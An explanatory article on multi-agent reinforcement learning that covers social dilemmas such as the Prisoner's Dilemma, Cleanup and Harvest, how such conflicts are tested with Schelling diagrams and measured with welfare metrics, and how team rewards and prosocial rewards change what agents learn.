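# Shared team rewards and inequity aversion in multi-agent reinforcement learning

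## Why agents that learn for themselves end up competing

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is any program that observes, acts and receives rewards, such as a character in a video game, a self-driving car among other cars, or a bidder in an electricity market. When each agent learns only from its own reward, the group often does badly. The agents use up a shared resource, or all leave a common chore to someone else, and each ends up with less than it could have had. Economists call this problem the tragedy of the commons when it occurs in fisheries and pastures. Researchers who train agents have a remedy that isn't available in a fishery, because they choose the reward each agent learns from. They can give every agent the group's total, let agents share part of one another's rewards,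 or penalise an agent for earning more or less than the rest.

### Rewards, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by repetition. At each time step it observes its surroundings and takes an action, and the environment gives it a new observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and is now usually a neural network. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards over one episode, which is a full play of the game from start to reset. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return. The agent acts more or less at random at first, but actions that lead to more reward become more frequent as training continues.

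Most algorithms also discount future rewards, so a reward that arrives $t$ steps later counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, an apple 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple now, and an apple 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth. In games where greedy behavior reduces rewards only much later, the agent therefore gives those losses little weight.

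A game with several learners (a Markov game) runs the same loop, except that the next state depends on all the agents' actions together and each agent has its own reward function. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, sort such games by how the rewards relate. In a cooperative game, all agents receive one common reward. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. In a mixed-motive game, agents receive individual rewards and have reasons both to help and to hinder one another. The trouble with shared resources and common chores arises in mixed-motive games.

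Learning is also harder when several agents learn at once. Each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies are changing too, so what worked a thousand episodes ago may no longer work. Du and colleagues list this non-stationarity among the basic difficulties of the field. A lone learner that improves its policy raises its return, more or less by definition, but in a group every agent can get better at responding to the others while all of their returns fall.

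We also need to distinguish the environment reward from the training reward. The environment reward is what the game gives an agent, for example 1 for an apple. The training reward is the number the learning algorithm receives, which a designer may define differently. Papers use different terms for the two. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, call them extrinsic and subjective reward. In *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026), where agents exchange opinions about one another, the training reward is the environment reward plus a reputation score between −1 and 1. Researchers still judge the group by its environment rewards, because otherwise a designer could appear to improve any group by adding ten to every agent's training reward. In this literature, a selfish agent is one whose training reward is only its own environment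 reward. The term doesn't imply a motive.

### A game in which defection always pays

In the smallest case of the problem, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting gains a player 1, while cooperating gains that player nothing and gives the other player 3. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) uses these rules to build the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of a social dilemma in game theory. In the table, player 1's payoff comes first.

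| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only player 2 decides whether player 1 receives the gift of 3. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so it is a dominant action, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The same is true for player 2. So both defect and get 1 each, although both could have had 3. The pair earns 6 with two cooperators, 4 with one and 2 with none, because each defection raises the defector's reward by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3.

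Willis and colleagues extend the game to larger groups by splitting the 3 equally among the other players. In a group of $n$, each player then receives 3 times the fraction of its co-players who cooperate, plus 1 if it defects itself. With three players, the payoff to any one of them looks like this:

| | No co-player cooperates | One co-player cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
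| Defect | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |

Defecting still earns a player 1 point more in every column, but in a larger group the harm is divided among more players. With ten players, a defection still makes the others lose 3 points in total, but each of the nine loses only a third of a point, so no single co-player has much reason to respond.

A learning agent arrives at defection without any of this reasoning. Whatever the others do at any stage of training, defecting earns the agent a reward 1 higher than cooperating would, so the updates push its policy toward defection. Wu ran almost this experiment with 15 agents, randomly regrouped into groups of five for each of 1,000 rounds. The payoffs were the same as in this game, except that the gift was 2 instead of 3. Agents that learned from the environment reward alone consistently defected, while agents with the reputation score in their training reward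 cooperated in about 95% of rounds.

Players who meet repeatedly can sometimes do better. Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, discourages defection by answering it with defection. But Willis and colleagues point out that this works only if players can detect defection and don't know which round is the last. Defection in a known last round can't be punished, so both players defect in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

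### When cooperation takes skill

Cooperating is a single move in the tables above, but in most real dilemmas an agent has to cooperate over many steps, often without seeing what the others are doing. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built this into the theory in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They define a sequential social dilemma as a game of many steps in which selfish policies benefit the individual but leave everyone worse off than mutual cooperation would (the formal conditions adapt the inequalities that define the Prisoner's Dilemma). The labels "cooperate" and "defect" now apply to whole policies, which can be more or less cooperative. Each agent sees only part of the map, but it can watch what another agent is starting to do and adjust. It must learn whether to cooperate at the same time as it learns how.

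The experiments by Leibo and colleagues are nearly ten years old and used tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, but they still show best why the extra steps matter. In the first game, Gathering, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Each player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Firing itself earns no reward. Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly the apples grew back and how long a removal lasted, trained the agents for 40 million steps, and counted shots. Agents fired often when apples were scarce or removals were long. They mostly left each other alone when apples were abundant, presumably because there is little to gain from removing a rival who can't eat the apples as fast as they grow.

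In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, and the reward is larger if both are there. A bigger bonus for joint captures, or a wider radius, led to more joint captures. Some pairs learned to find each other first and then hunt together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues then played the cooperative and uncooperative policies from each game against each other and averaged the returns, which reduces a long game to a two-by-two table like the one above. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, and Wolfpack produced other kinds of dilemma as well. Although the two games could have the same kind of table, larger networks made the Gathering agents more aggressive and the Wolfpack agents more cooperative. The researchers' explanation is that hitting a moving rival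 takes more capacity than picking apples, while hunting in a pair takes more than hunting alone. They inferred this from the curves and did not test it separately, but the result itself shows that more capable learners do not always become more cooperative on their own, because the effect depends on the game.

### Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the later research uses two other games, Cleanup and Harvest. In the standard form of both, set by Hughes and colleagues, five agents move about a grid, each sees a 15-by-15-square window, and each apple an agent eats gives it a reward of 1. Cleanup represents dilemmas in which somebody has to make a sacrifice to provide something everyone will share, and Harvest represents those in which everybody has to hold back from taking too much.

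Cleanup has an apple field and a river some distance away. At each step, a new patch of waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until waste covers 40% of it. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and stop growing at 40%. Each episode begins with enough waste to stop growth, so no agent can eat until one cleans. Agents clean with a special beam. Cleaning earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples. An agent therefore earns the most by free-riding, that is, staying in the field while others clean, but if all five agents do this, they all earn zero.

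Harvest has only apples, and they grow back according to how many others are near. The chance per step that an eaten apple reappears, and the average wait this implies, are:

| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Thinning a patch of apples slows its regrowth tenfold, and eating the last apple stops it from regrowing for the rest of the episode. An agent that eats the last apple gains a reward of 1 immediately, but all five agents lose the patch. If the agent leaves the apple, the patch may recover, but any of the other four may eat the apple a moment later. Discounting further favors eating it, because future harvests are hundreds of steps away.

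Both games also give every agent a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the reward of the agent that fired and 50 from the target's, while a miss has no effect. A group can use fines to discipline a greedy member, but nobody receives the lost reward, so each fine lowers the group's total by 51, the value of 51 apples.

Raw numbers are hard to compare across papers because versions of the games differ. In *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Harvest apples grow back more slowly (at most 0.025 per step), and the Cleanup river stays clean for the first 50 steps, but after that it takes at least three cleaners to keep apples growing. Other versions replace the fine with a time-out beam, which removes the target from play for a number of steps but doesn't change its rewards.

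### What selfish learners did to the commons

The time-out beam comes from the game that later became Harvest. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) first put a single agent on a small map, where it could have eaten everything and ruined its own supply. Instead, it learned a nearly optimal, sustainable route. This suggests that a reinforcement learning agent can handle such delayed consequences when it bears all of them itself.

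With several selfish learners on a larger map, training went through three phases. Perolat and colleagues call the first, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, naïvety. The agents wandered, ate the apples they came across, and learned to head for dense patches. They also learned not to use the beam, because it earned them no reward. Apples stayed plentiful, and the group's total reward was close to its peak for the whole of training.

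The agents then became so good at harvesting that the apples had no time to grow back, and none remained about 500 steps into each episode. At the low point, every agent was worse off than at the start of training, when they all moved at random, and the group collected less than half as many apples as it had then.

Recovery began around episode 1,500. Once apples were scarce, an agent could hit a neighbour with the beam to remove a competitor for 25 steps. The agents learned to do this, at first only when apples were extremely scarce and later even when they were relatively plentiful. With some of the group out of the game at any moment, fewer agents were harvesting apples, and the total rose to slightly above its original level. Perolat and colleagues named this phase maturity. The recovery owed little to restraint, since the learned policies were much less sustainable when the researchers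 disabled the beam.

In a further experiment, only one of twelve agents had the beam. That agent used it to hold a territory, harvested sustainably inside it, and earned more than the other eleven, who exhausted the rest of the map. Inequality rose where walls made territories easier to defend. Late in training, an agent always did better by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the group earned most when seven of its members did not use it.

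Newer agents trained on their own rewards fail in the same way as the 2017 agents. A year later, Hughes and colleagues used a different learning algorithm, and their selfish baseline failed in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Wu's 2026 version of Harvest, with ten agents and a time-out beam, selfish learners peaked early at about 67 apples each, then fell to about 50 as they learned to deplete the patches. The average step at which they collected their rewards moved from around 480 to around 260, a sign that they were eating early and then finding nothing. Wu reports no late recovery like the one in 2017, possibly because the map or the length of training differed. Selfish learners also did poorly in modern, much faster software, where Guo and colleagues measured a mean return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 on the open Harvest map. The same algorithm reached 420 on that Harvest map when they changed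 only the training reward.

### Repression of competition

Groups of living things face the same conflict between what benefits a member and what benefits the group, and some have overcome it. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation*, by the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2003), gives a general account of how. Repression of competition is any arrangement that stops members of a group from gaining at one another's expense. Members can then increase their own success only by making the whole group more productive.

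Frank's first example is meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Chromosomes come in pairs, and only one of each pair goes into a given egg or sperm cell. In fair meiosis each has an equal chance, so a chromosome can't gain at its partner's expense. It can leave more copies only if the whole organism has more offspring, and so the genes in a genome work together closely enough that people usually think of the genome as a single thing. The exceptions show that this fairness has to be enforced. In meiotic drive, a chromosome gets into more than half of the eggs or sperm, at the expense of its partner.

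In Frank's models, how much the members of a group restrain themselves depends on relatedness. Without policing, competitiveness settles at $1 - r$, where $r$ measures how closely an individual is related to its group, so unrelated neighbours compete at full strength. An earlier paper, *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups* (Frank, 1995), had already concluded that self-restraint is not enough for complex societies to evolve, and that they also need mutual policing and enforced fairness. Selfish learners resemble the unrelated neighbours, since one agent's training reward does not depend on how another agent fares.

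A designer can make each agent's training reward depend on how the others do. This represses competition less strictly than fair meiosis does, because the agent can still take the last apple and only its training discourages this, but the aim is the same. The bluntest method is a team reward, in which every agent learns from the group's total. In the two-player game, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting still gains 1, but the other player loses 3, so the total falls by 2 and the training reward falls with it.

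Reward exchange is a partial form of sharing in which each agent keeps a fraction of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Suppose that, before the exchange, a player who switches to defection raises its own reward by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. If both players keep half of their rewards, the defector gains 0.5 from its own reward and loses 1.5 from the other's, a net loss of 1. If both keep nine tenths, the defector still comes out ahead.

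Inequity aversion keeps each agent's reward separate and subtracts a penalty for inequality. Hughes and colleagues took the idea from behavioural economics, where it explains why people in experiments turn down unequal deals. In the two-player game, a lone defector earns 4 while its partner earns 0, and a large enough penalty on that gap outweighs the extra 1 the defector gained. An agent can also be penalised for earning less than the others. In Harvest, this gives it a reason to give up 1 unit of reward to use the fining beam when a neighbour earns more than it does.

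## Checking that a conflict exists and choosing what to measure

Before changing any reward, a designer should check that agents gain individually from what harms the group. Selfish learners can also do badly for other reasons. They may explore too little, or fail to link a reward to the action that caused it hundreds of steps earlier. In those cases, sharing rewards would address a conflict of interest that the group doesn't have, and might make learning harder.

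The rules of a game often don't show whether a conflict exists. In a one-shot game, anyone can read the payoffs from a table, but in a game with a map, random regrowth and a thousand steps, nobody can tell from the rules what a policy will earn. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) covers a game run both with people and as a computer model, under somewhat different settings. The researchers tested each version separately to confirm that it was a dilemma.

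### Fear and greed

With two players, four payoffs matter. Each player gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ (for temptation) and the cooperator gets $S$ (for sucker). Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$, and if at least one of two motives for defecting is present. These motives are greed ($T > R$), where defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating if the partner cooperates, and fear ($P > S$), where it does so if the partner defects. The inequality $2R > T + S$ excludes games in which two players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

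| Game | $R$ | $S$ | $T$ | $P$ | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | no | yes |

The motive for defecting affects what a remedy has to do. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators have no reason to change, so a remedy only has to get both to start cooperating. In the other two games, each player would rather defect on a cooperating partner, so cooperation tends to break down even after it has begun.

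Hughes and colleagues extended the conditions to groups of $N$. Let $C(x)$ be the average return of a cooperator when $x$ of its co-players cooperate, and $D(x)$ the average return of a defector in the same company. The game is a dilemma if:

- $C(N-1) > D(0)$, so everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect;
- $C(N-1) > C(0)$, so a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors;
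- $D(x) > C(x)$ when $x$ is small (fear), when $x$ is large (greed), or both.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots $C$ and $D$ as two curves against $x$. The gap between them at any point is what one agent gains by defecting, given what the others are doing. The three-player Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section gives two parallel rising lines, with the defectors' line higher by 1 everywhere. Each agent therefore always gains 1 by defecting, but doing so lowers $x$ for the other agents, which reduces their payoffs whether they cooperate or defect.

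The diagram also shows where a group might settle. A group is stable if no cooperator would gain by defecting and no defector would gain by cooperating. When the defectors' curve starts below the cooperators' and later crosses it, as in Chicken, the stable group contains both cooperators and defectors.

The version by Hughes and colleagues has no counterpart to $2R > T + S$, so it includes games in which the pair earns more when one agent defects than when both cooperate. For example, a game with $R = 3$, $S = 0$, $T = 7$ and $P = 1$ meets all their conditions, but the pair earns 7 with one defector and 6 with none. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, require the total to rise whenever any agent switches from defecting to cooperating, whatever the others do. They also require that everyone prefer mutual cooperation to mutual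 defection, and that each agent gain from defecting in at least one situation.

### Running the test

To draw the diagram for a real game, a researcher needs some policies that cooperate and some that defect. One way to get them is to restrict what agents can do. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues made cooperators by preventing some agents from gathering apples where few were left. In Cleanup, they made free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small group reward to encourage them to clean. Another way is to train the two kinds of agents on different rewards. For the nine games in SocialJax, Guo and colleagues used agents trained on the team reward as cooperators and agents trained on their individual rewards as defectors.

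The next step is to mix the policies in every proportion. With seven agents, there are eight possible mixtures, from no cooperators to seven. Willis and colleagues ran 225 episodes with each mixture and averaged the returns of cooperators and defectors separately. These averages give the two curves, and adding up all the agents' returns gives a third for the group's total. If agents differ in ability or reward, a single pair of curves would average over the differences, so *Fairness over Equality* (2026) draws a separate pair for each type of agent.

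Harvest clearly passed Willis and colleagues' test, since defecting always gave the individual more reward and each added cooperator raised the total reward. Clean Up (their version of Cleanup) also passed. Its total reward jumped when a second agent cooperated, because a single cleaner can't keep up with the pollution. They also estimated how much of its own reward each agent could keep in these games and still cooperate.

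The weakness of the method is that the curves depend on which policies stand for cooperation and defection. Cooperation in these games comes in degrees, and Leibo and colleagues had to pick thresholds on a measure such as how often an agent fires its beam, leaving the policies in between unclassified. In Cleanup, the defectors in three papers have little in common:

- Those of Hughes and colleagues cannot clean at all.
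- Those of Willis and colleagues do clean, but usually wait until the river is dirtier than the cooperators would allow.
- Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, used a language model, GPT-6-Luna, for all five agents and told the defectors in their prompt to care only about their own score. Nothing forbade them to clean.

In OpenSocialJax's cleaning game, greed was a reason to defect but fear was not. A lone cooperator among defectors earned more than it would have by defecting too, because apples grow only if somebody cleans.

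Harvest gives conflicting results as well. Willis and colleagues found that defecting earned an agent more reward than cooperating, however many co-players cooperated. Guo and colleagues found fear but no greed on SocialJax's open map. An agent did better by cooperating when all its co-players cooperated, although a single defector hurt everyone else badly. The maps and the trained policies both differed, so it's hard to say which caused the disagreement. A Schelling diagram is evidence only about the policies researchers tried, so it can't rule out an untried policy that would serve both the individual and the group.

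### Externality Mushrooms

Such a policy turned up in Externality Mushrooms, a five-player game from Melting Pot, Google DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games. The payoffs look like a textbook conflict:

| Mushroom | Reward to the eater | Reward to each other agent | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |

There are also orange mushrooms, which destroy red ones when an agent eats them. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

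Willis and colleagues trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one player and gradually adding the others. They then made the agents share more and more of their rewards. Sharing raised the total reward in Harvest and Clean Up, but it fell slightly in Externality Mushrooms.

They drew a Schelling diagram to find out why. The cooperators were the agents from the gradual training, which had the highest total, and the defectors were agents trained from scratch in the full group of five. Both kinds had learned only from their own rewards. Their definition of a dilemma requires each added cooperator to raise the total, but the total was highest with one defector present. An agent also generally earned more for itself by playing the cooperative policy, so the game was not a dilemma by their definition.

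Agents following the cooperative policy ate more green mushrooms. An agent that eats a green mushroom instead of a red one immediately gives up 0.6 in reward. But more green mushrooms then grow, and the agent receives another 0.4 each time a co-player eats one, so two of these rewards exceed the loss. The agents trained from scratch never discovered this, because the extra rewards arrive many steps later. They ate almost only red mushrooms, and each earned less than it could have.

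Gradual training helped because a green mushroom gives its eater a reward of $2/n$ in a group of $n$. A lone player gets 2 for a green mushroom and 1 for a red one, so green is obviously the better choice. By the time there are five players and the immediate reward for green has dropped to 0.4, the agents are already in the habit of eating green mushrooms and can learn that doing so is still worthwhile in the long run.

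The agents trained from scratch had a low total because they had failed to learn, and better training on the same selfish reward fixed the problem. Their results had looked like a tragedy of the commons, so it makes sense to try better training before concluding that a game needs shared rewards. Adding players gradually can also show where a real conflict begins. In Harvest, all five training runs kept good totals with two to four players, but performance collapsed with five to seven.

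The result may not carry over to other versions of the game. Guo and colleagues rebuilt it for SocialJax and changed some of the rules (an orange mushroom reduces every agent's reward by 0.2, for example). Their diagram showed fear, and sharing raised the mean return from 232 to as much as 415. The rule changes may explain why the results differ. But a gain from sharing doesn't prove that a conflict exists, since shared rewards can also lead agents to a policy that selfish learners would have preferred if they had found it.

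### What the total hides

Once a conflict is established, the designer has to decide what would count as an improvement. The usual measure is the collective return, the sum of all agents' returns (some papers divide it by the number of agents or of time steps). It ignores who receives the reward. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) acknowledges that its own score, the return per head, has this limitation. In one Harvest map with walled orchards, agents could either shut the others out or take turns, and taking turns would not score higher for being fairer.

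Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can describe a group with mixed motives, and added a measure of equality based on the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. If agent $i$ has return $R_i$, then

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}.$$

The numerator adds up the differences in return between all pairs of agents, and the denominator scales them by the group's total return. $E$ is 1 when all returns are equal and $1/N$ when one agent gets all the return.

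Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also report the lowest individual return and Nash welfare. Nash welfare is a geometric mean, so it rewards both a high total and an even division. For returns that are never negative, their formula is

$$W = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln(1 + R_i)\right) - 1.$$

The added 1 is needed because a single zero would otherwise bring the whole measure to zero.

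Suppose two groups of five agents each collect 500 apples in total. In one group, every agent gets 100. In the other, the agents get 200, 150, 150, 0 and 0, perhaps because the last two spend all their time cleaning.

| Measure | Equal group | Group with two agents at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Collective return | 500 | 500 |
| Equality | 1 | 0.56 |
| Lowest individual return | 100 | 0 |
| Nash welfare | 100 | 20.5 |

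The collective return is the same for both groups, while Nash welfare differs almost fivefold. The size of that difference depends partly on the added 1. If each apple gave a reward of 10, Nash welfare would be about 84 for the unequal group and 1,000 for the equal group, a much larger ratio for the same behaviour. Nash welfare can therefore be compared only between groups whose rewards are on the same scale.

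Equality, $E$, also has problems as a measure. If five agents eat only two apples between them, $E$ can't exceed 0.4, however fairly they behave. Fines can also push returns below zero, and then $E$ may fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, one set of inequity-averse agents in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest finished with a collective return of −1,935.

It also matters when one averages the returns. If two agents alternate between cleaning and eating from one episode to the next, each episode looks unequal even though they earn the same over time. Mohamed and colleagues average each agent's return over many episodes before computing anything else, so that taking turns counts as fair.

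Other measures describe how the group earned its rewards. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. Agents that eat steadily through a 1,000-step episode score about 500, and a much lower score suggests that they depleted the apples early. Sustainability has to be read alongside the total reward, because a group that ate a single apple at step 900 would score 900. Peace, which applies to games with a time-out beam, is the average number of agents in play at any moment. Perolat and colleagues took a fall in peace as the sign that the late recovery in Harvest did not come from restraint.

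Researchers also count cooperative acts, such as waste cleared or blue mushrooms eaten. In OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues compute an effective number of cleaners, $1/\sum_i s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the cleaning. This number is 5 when five agents clean equally and 2 when two agents split all the work equally. It could fall because agents are free-riding or because they are dividing the labour sensibly, so Guo and colleagues also check whether total cleaning falls.

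An agent that harvests nothing may still be helping the group. When Willis and colleagues introduced reward sharing in Clean Up, one agent cleaned full-time and ate no apples, so its training reward came entirely from the others' harvests. This division of labour may be ideal if one company owns all the agents, but if each agent earns for a different person, the cleaner's owner gets nothing unless rewards are also shared outside training.

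The choice of measure can change which design ranks best. In Clean Up, the most productive group that Mohamed and colleagues trained collected 1,530 apples, an average of about 300 per agent, but its poorest agent earned nothing and its Nash welfare was 70. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning. Another group, trained with a penalty for inequality, collected about 12% fewer apples but divided the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and its Nash welfare was 270. Across all the settings Mohamed and colleagues tried in Clean Up, selecting by collective return led to a different kind of learner than selecting by Nash welfare.

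## Giving every agent the same team reward

The simplest change a designer can make is to add up all the agents' environment rewards at each time step and train every agent on the total. If $r_j^t$ is the environment reward of agent $j$ at step $t$, then each of the $n$ agents learns from

$$R^t = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j^t.$$

Some researchers use the mean reward instead of the sum. This divides every outcome by the same factor, $n$, so it doesn't affect which policies are best. Sharing rewards doesn't change the game itself. An apple still gives 1 to the agent that eats it, but when training uses the sum, every agent receives that 1.

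In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, both players now learn from a single number:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 6 | 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4 | 2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 6 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Cooperating is better by 2 in both cases, so it is the dominant action. The updates that used to push both policies toward defection now push them toward cooperation. Cooperation is dominant for any group size, because each defection lowers the total by 2.

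In Harvest, every agent now receives the same reward for an apple, whoever eats it, so an agent has no reason to hurry to eat the last apple in a patch before another agent does. Every agent also benefits from apples that grow back later, although discounting makes them worth less.

### Shared interests and poor conventions

A team reward removes the conflict of interest completely, but the agents may still end up with a bad joint policy. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves both points. Policies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. The best joint policy for a team is always an equilibrium, because no change can raise the shared reward any further. But there can be other, worse equilibria. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive 0 if they both choose 0, $K$ if they both choose 1, and $-P$ if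 they differ. If both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, since it would then get $-P$. $K$ can be arbitrarily large, so there is no limit to how much reward the team can miss.

Learners do get stuck like this. In the climbing game, one of the test games that Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) used in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, both agents receive the number in the cell:

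| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 1: B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

Early in training, both agents choose more or less at random. Agent 1 averages 3.7 from A, −7.7 from B and −6.3 from C, so it learns to prefer A. Agent 2 averages −6.3 from A, −5.7 from B and 1.7 from C, so it learns to prefer C. These choices give a team reward of 5. Agent 2 can raise it to 6 by switching to B, and agent 1 can then raise it to 7 by also switching to B. After that, neither agent can improve the reward alone. The best reward, 11, requires both to switch at once, and if only one agent makes its half of the switch, the reward is −30.

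Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022) report in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that many of the algorithms Papoudakis and colleagues tested never found the climbing game's best payoff, 11. In their own algorithm, each agent values its actions by assuming that the others will respond with whatever is best for it, which is reasonable when all of them want the same outcome. In the climbing game, agent 1 then values its three actions at 6, 7 and 11, and agent 2 values its own at 11, 7 and 5, so they choose the pair of actions that pays 11. The algorithm found the best equilibrium in every small matrix game they tried, and it was the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of their larger tasks. Its drawback is that it has to compare joint actions, and five agents with eight actions each have 32,768 of them.

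A method that needs less computation is to make agents optimistic, so that they give more weight to good results than to bad ones. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses optimism to choose which actions to try. This led agents to the best joint action in matrix games where two standard team-reward algorithms had converged on a worse one. Optimism could mislead agents in a very random game, where a good result may reflect luck rather than what the partner can do.

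Agents with the same reward may also know different things. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors, and two rescuers each get a private hint that is right 80% of the time. Both score 10 if they both enter the right door and −10 if they both enter the wrong one. If they score −20 for splitting up, following the hints averages −0.4, and they do best by ignoring the hints and always entering the same door, which averages 0. If they score only −2 for splitting up, following the hints averages 5.36. A planner who saw both hints would average 6 in either case. So agents that ignore useful observations haven't necessarily failed to learn.

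### Prosocial learners in the Stag Hunt

An early study of pooled rewards, Peysakhovich and Lerer's *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017), looked at games in which fear is the only obstacle to cooperation. Two players either hunt a stag or forage. Each gets 2 if both hunt, a forager always gets 1, and a player that hunts alone gets $g$, which the researchers varied. A prosocial agent learns from

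$$(1-\alpha) \times \text{own reward} + \alpha \times \text{partner's reward}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $\alpha = 0.5$ it learns from the mean of the two rewards, which is a team reward.

Peysakhovich and Lerer worked out how likely an agent must think it is that its partner will hunt before hunting becomes the better choice. For these payoffs, their formula reduces to

$$p^* = \frac{(1-\alpha)(1-g)}{2-g}.$$

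| Reward for hunting alone ($g$) | Selfish agent | Agent with team reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −2 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| −8 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

A selfish agent is penalized only when it hunts alone. An agent with the team reward is also penalized when it forages and its partner hunts alone. Its threshold stays below one half however bad $g$ is, so it will learn to hunt if its partner is equally likely to hunt or forage.

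The experimental results were mostly consistent with this. Selfish pairs did badly, and making one agent prosocial led more pairs to hunt, although some still failed. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, presumably because a partner that keeps hunting makes it safe for the other to hunt.

This did not carry over to all larger groups. A single prosocial agent made a big difference at the center of a five-agent star, where the other four played only with it, but had little influence when all five played with one another. In the weak-link game, where each of five agents chooses an effort $e_i$ from 0 to 5 and earns $A \min_j(e_j) - e_i$, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. These agents learned from a mix of their own reward and the group average, but a full team reward has the same weakness. If everyone chooses 2 and one agent moves up to 3, the lowest effort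 is still 2, and the team's total reward falls by 1.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural networks on four longer two-player games, including a modified version of the Atari game Pong. Prosocial rewards generally helped, but how much they helped depended on what the agents happened to try early in training. In a stag hunt on a 5-by-5 grid, making only one agent prosocial made little difference. The stag chases the nearest agent, and that agent learns to run away because it tends to get hurt before its partner arrives. Another game has plants that are worth more to both players if left to ripen. One prosocial agent was enough to help in that game, since a patient agent leaves ripe plants for the other to discover.

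These games are all versions of the Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner would exploit a lone prosocial agent, as Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge, so the designer has to change every agent's reward.

### Nine games with and without a team reward

Guo and colleagues trained agents in the nine SocialJax games, which have between two and seven players, on either their individual rewards or the team's total. The learning algorithm was the same in both cases. Each agent saw a window of 11 by 11 squares, and training in Clean Up lasted 300 million steps. One neural network controlled all the agents in a game, with each agent acting on its own observations. The learning curves were essentially the same when each agent had its own network, which suggests that sharing a network did not make cooperation easier.

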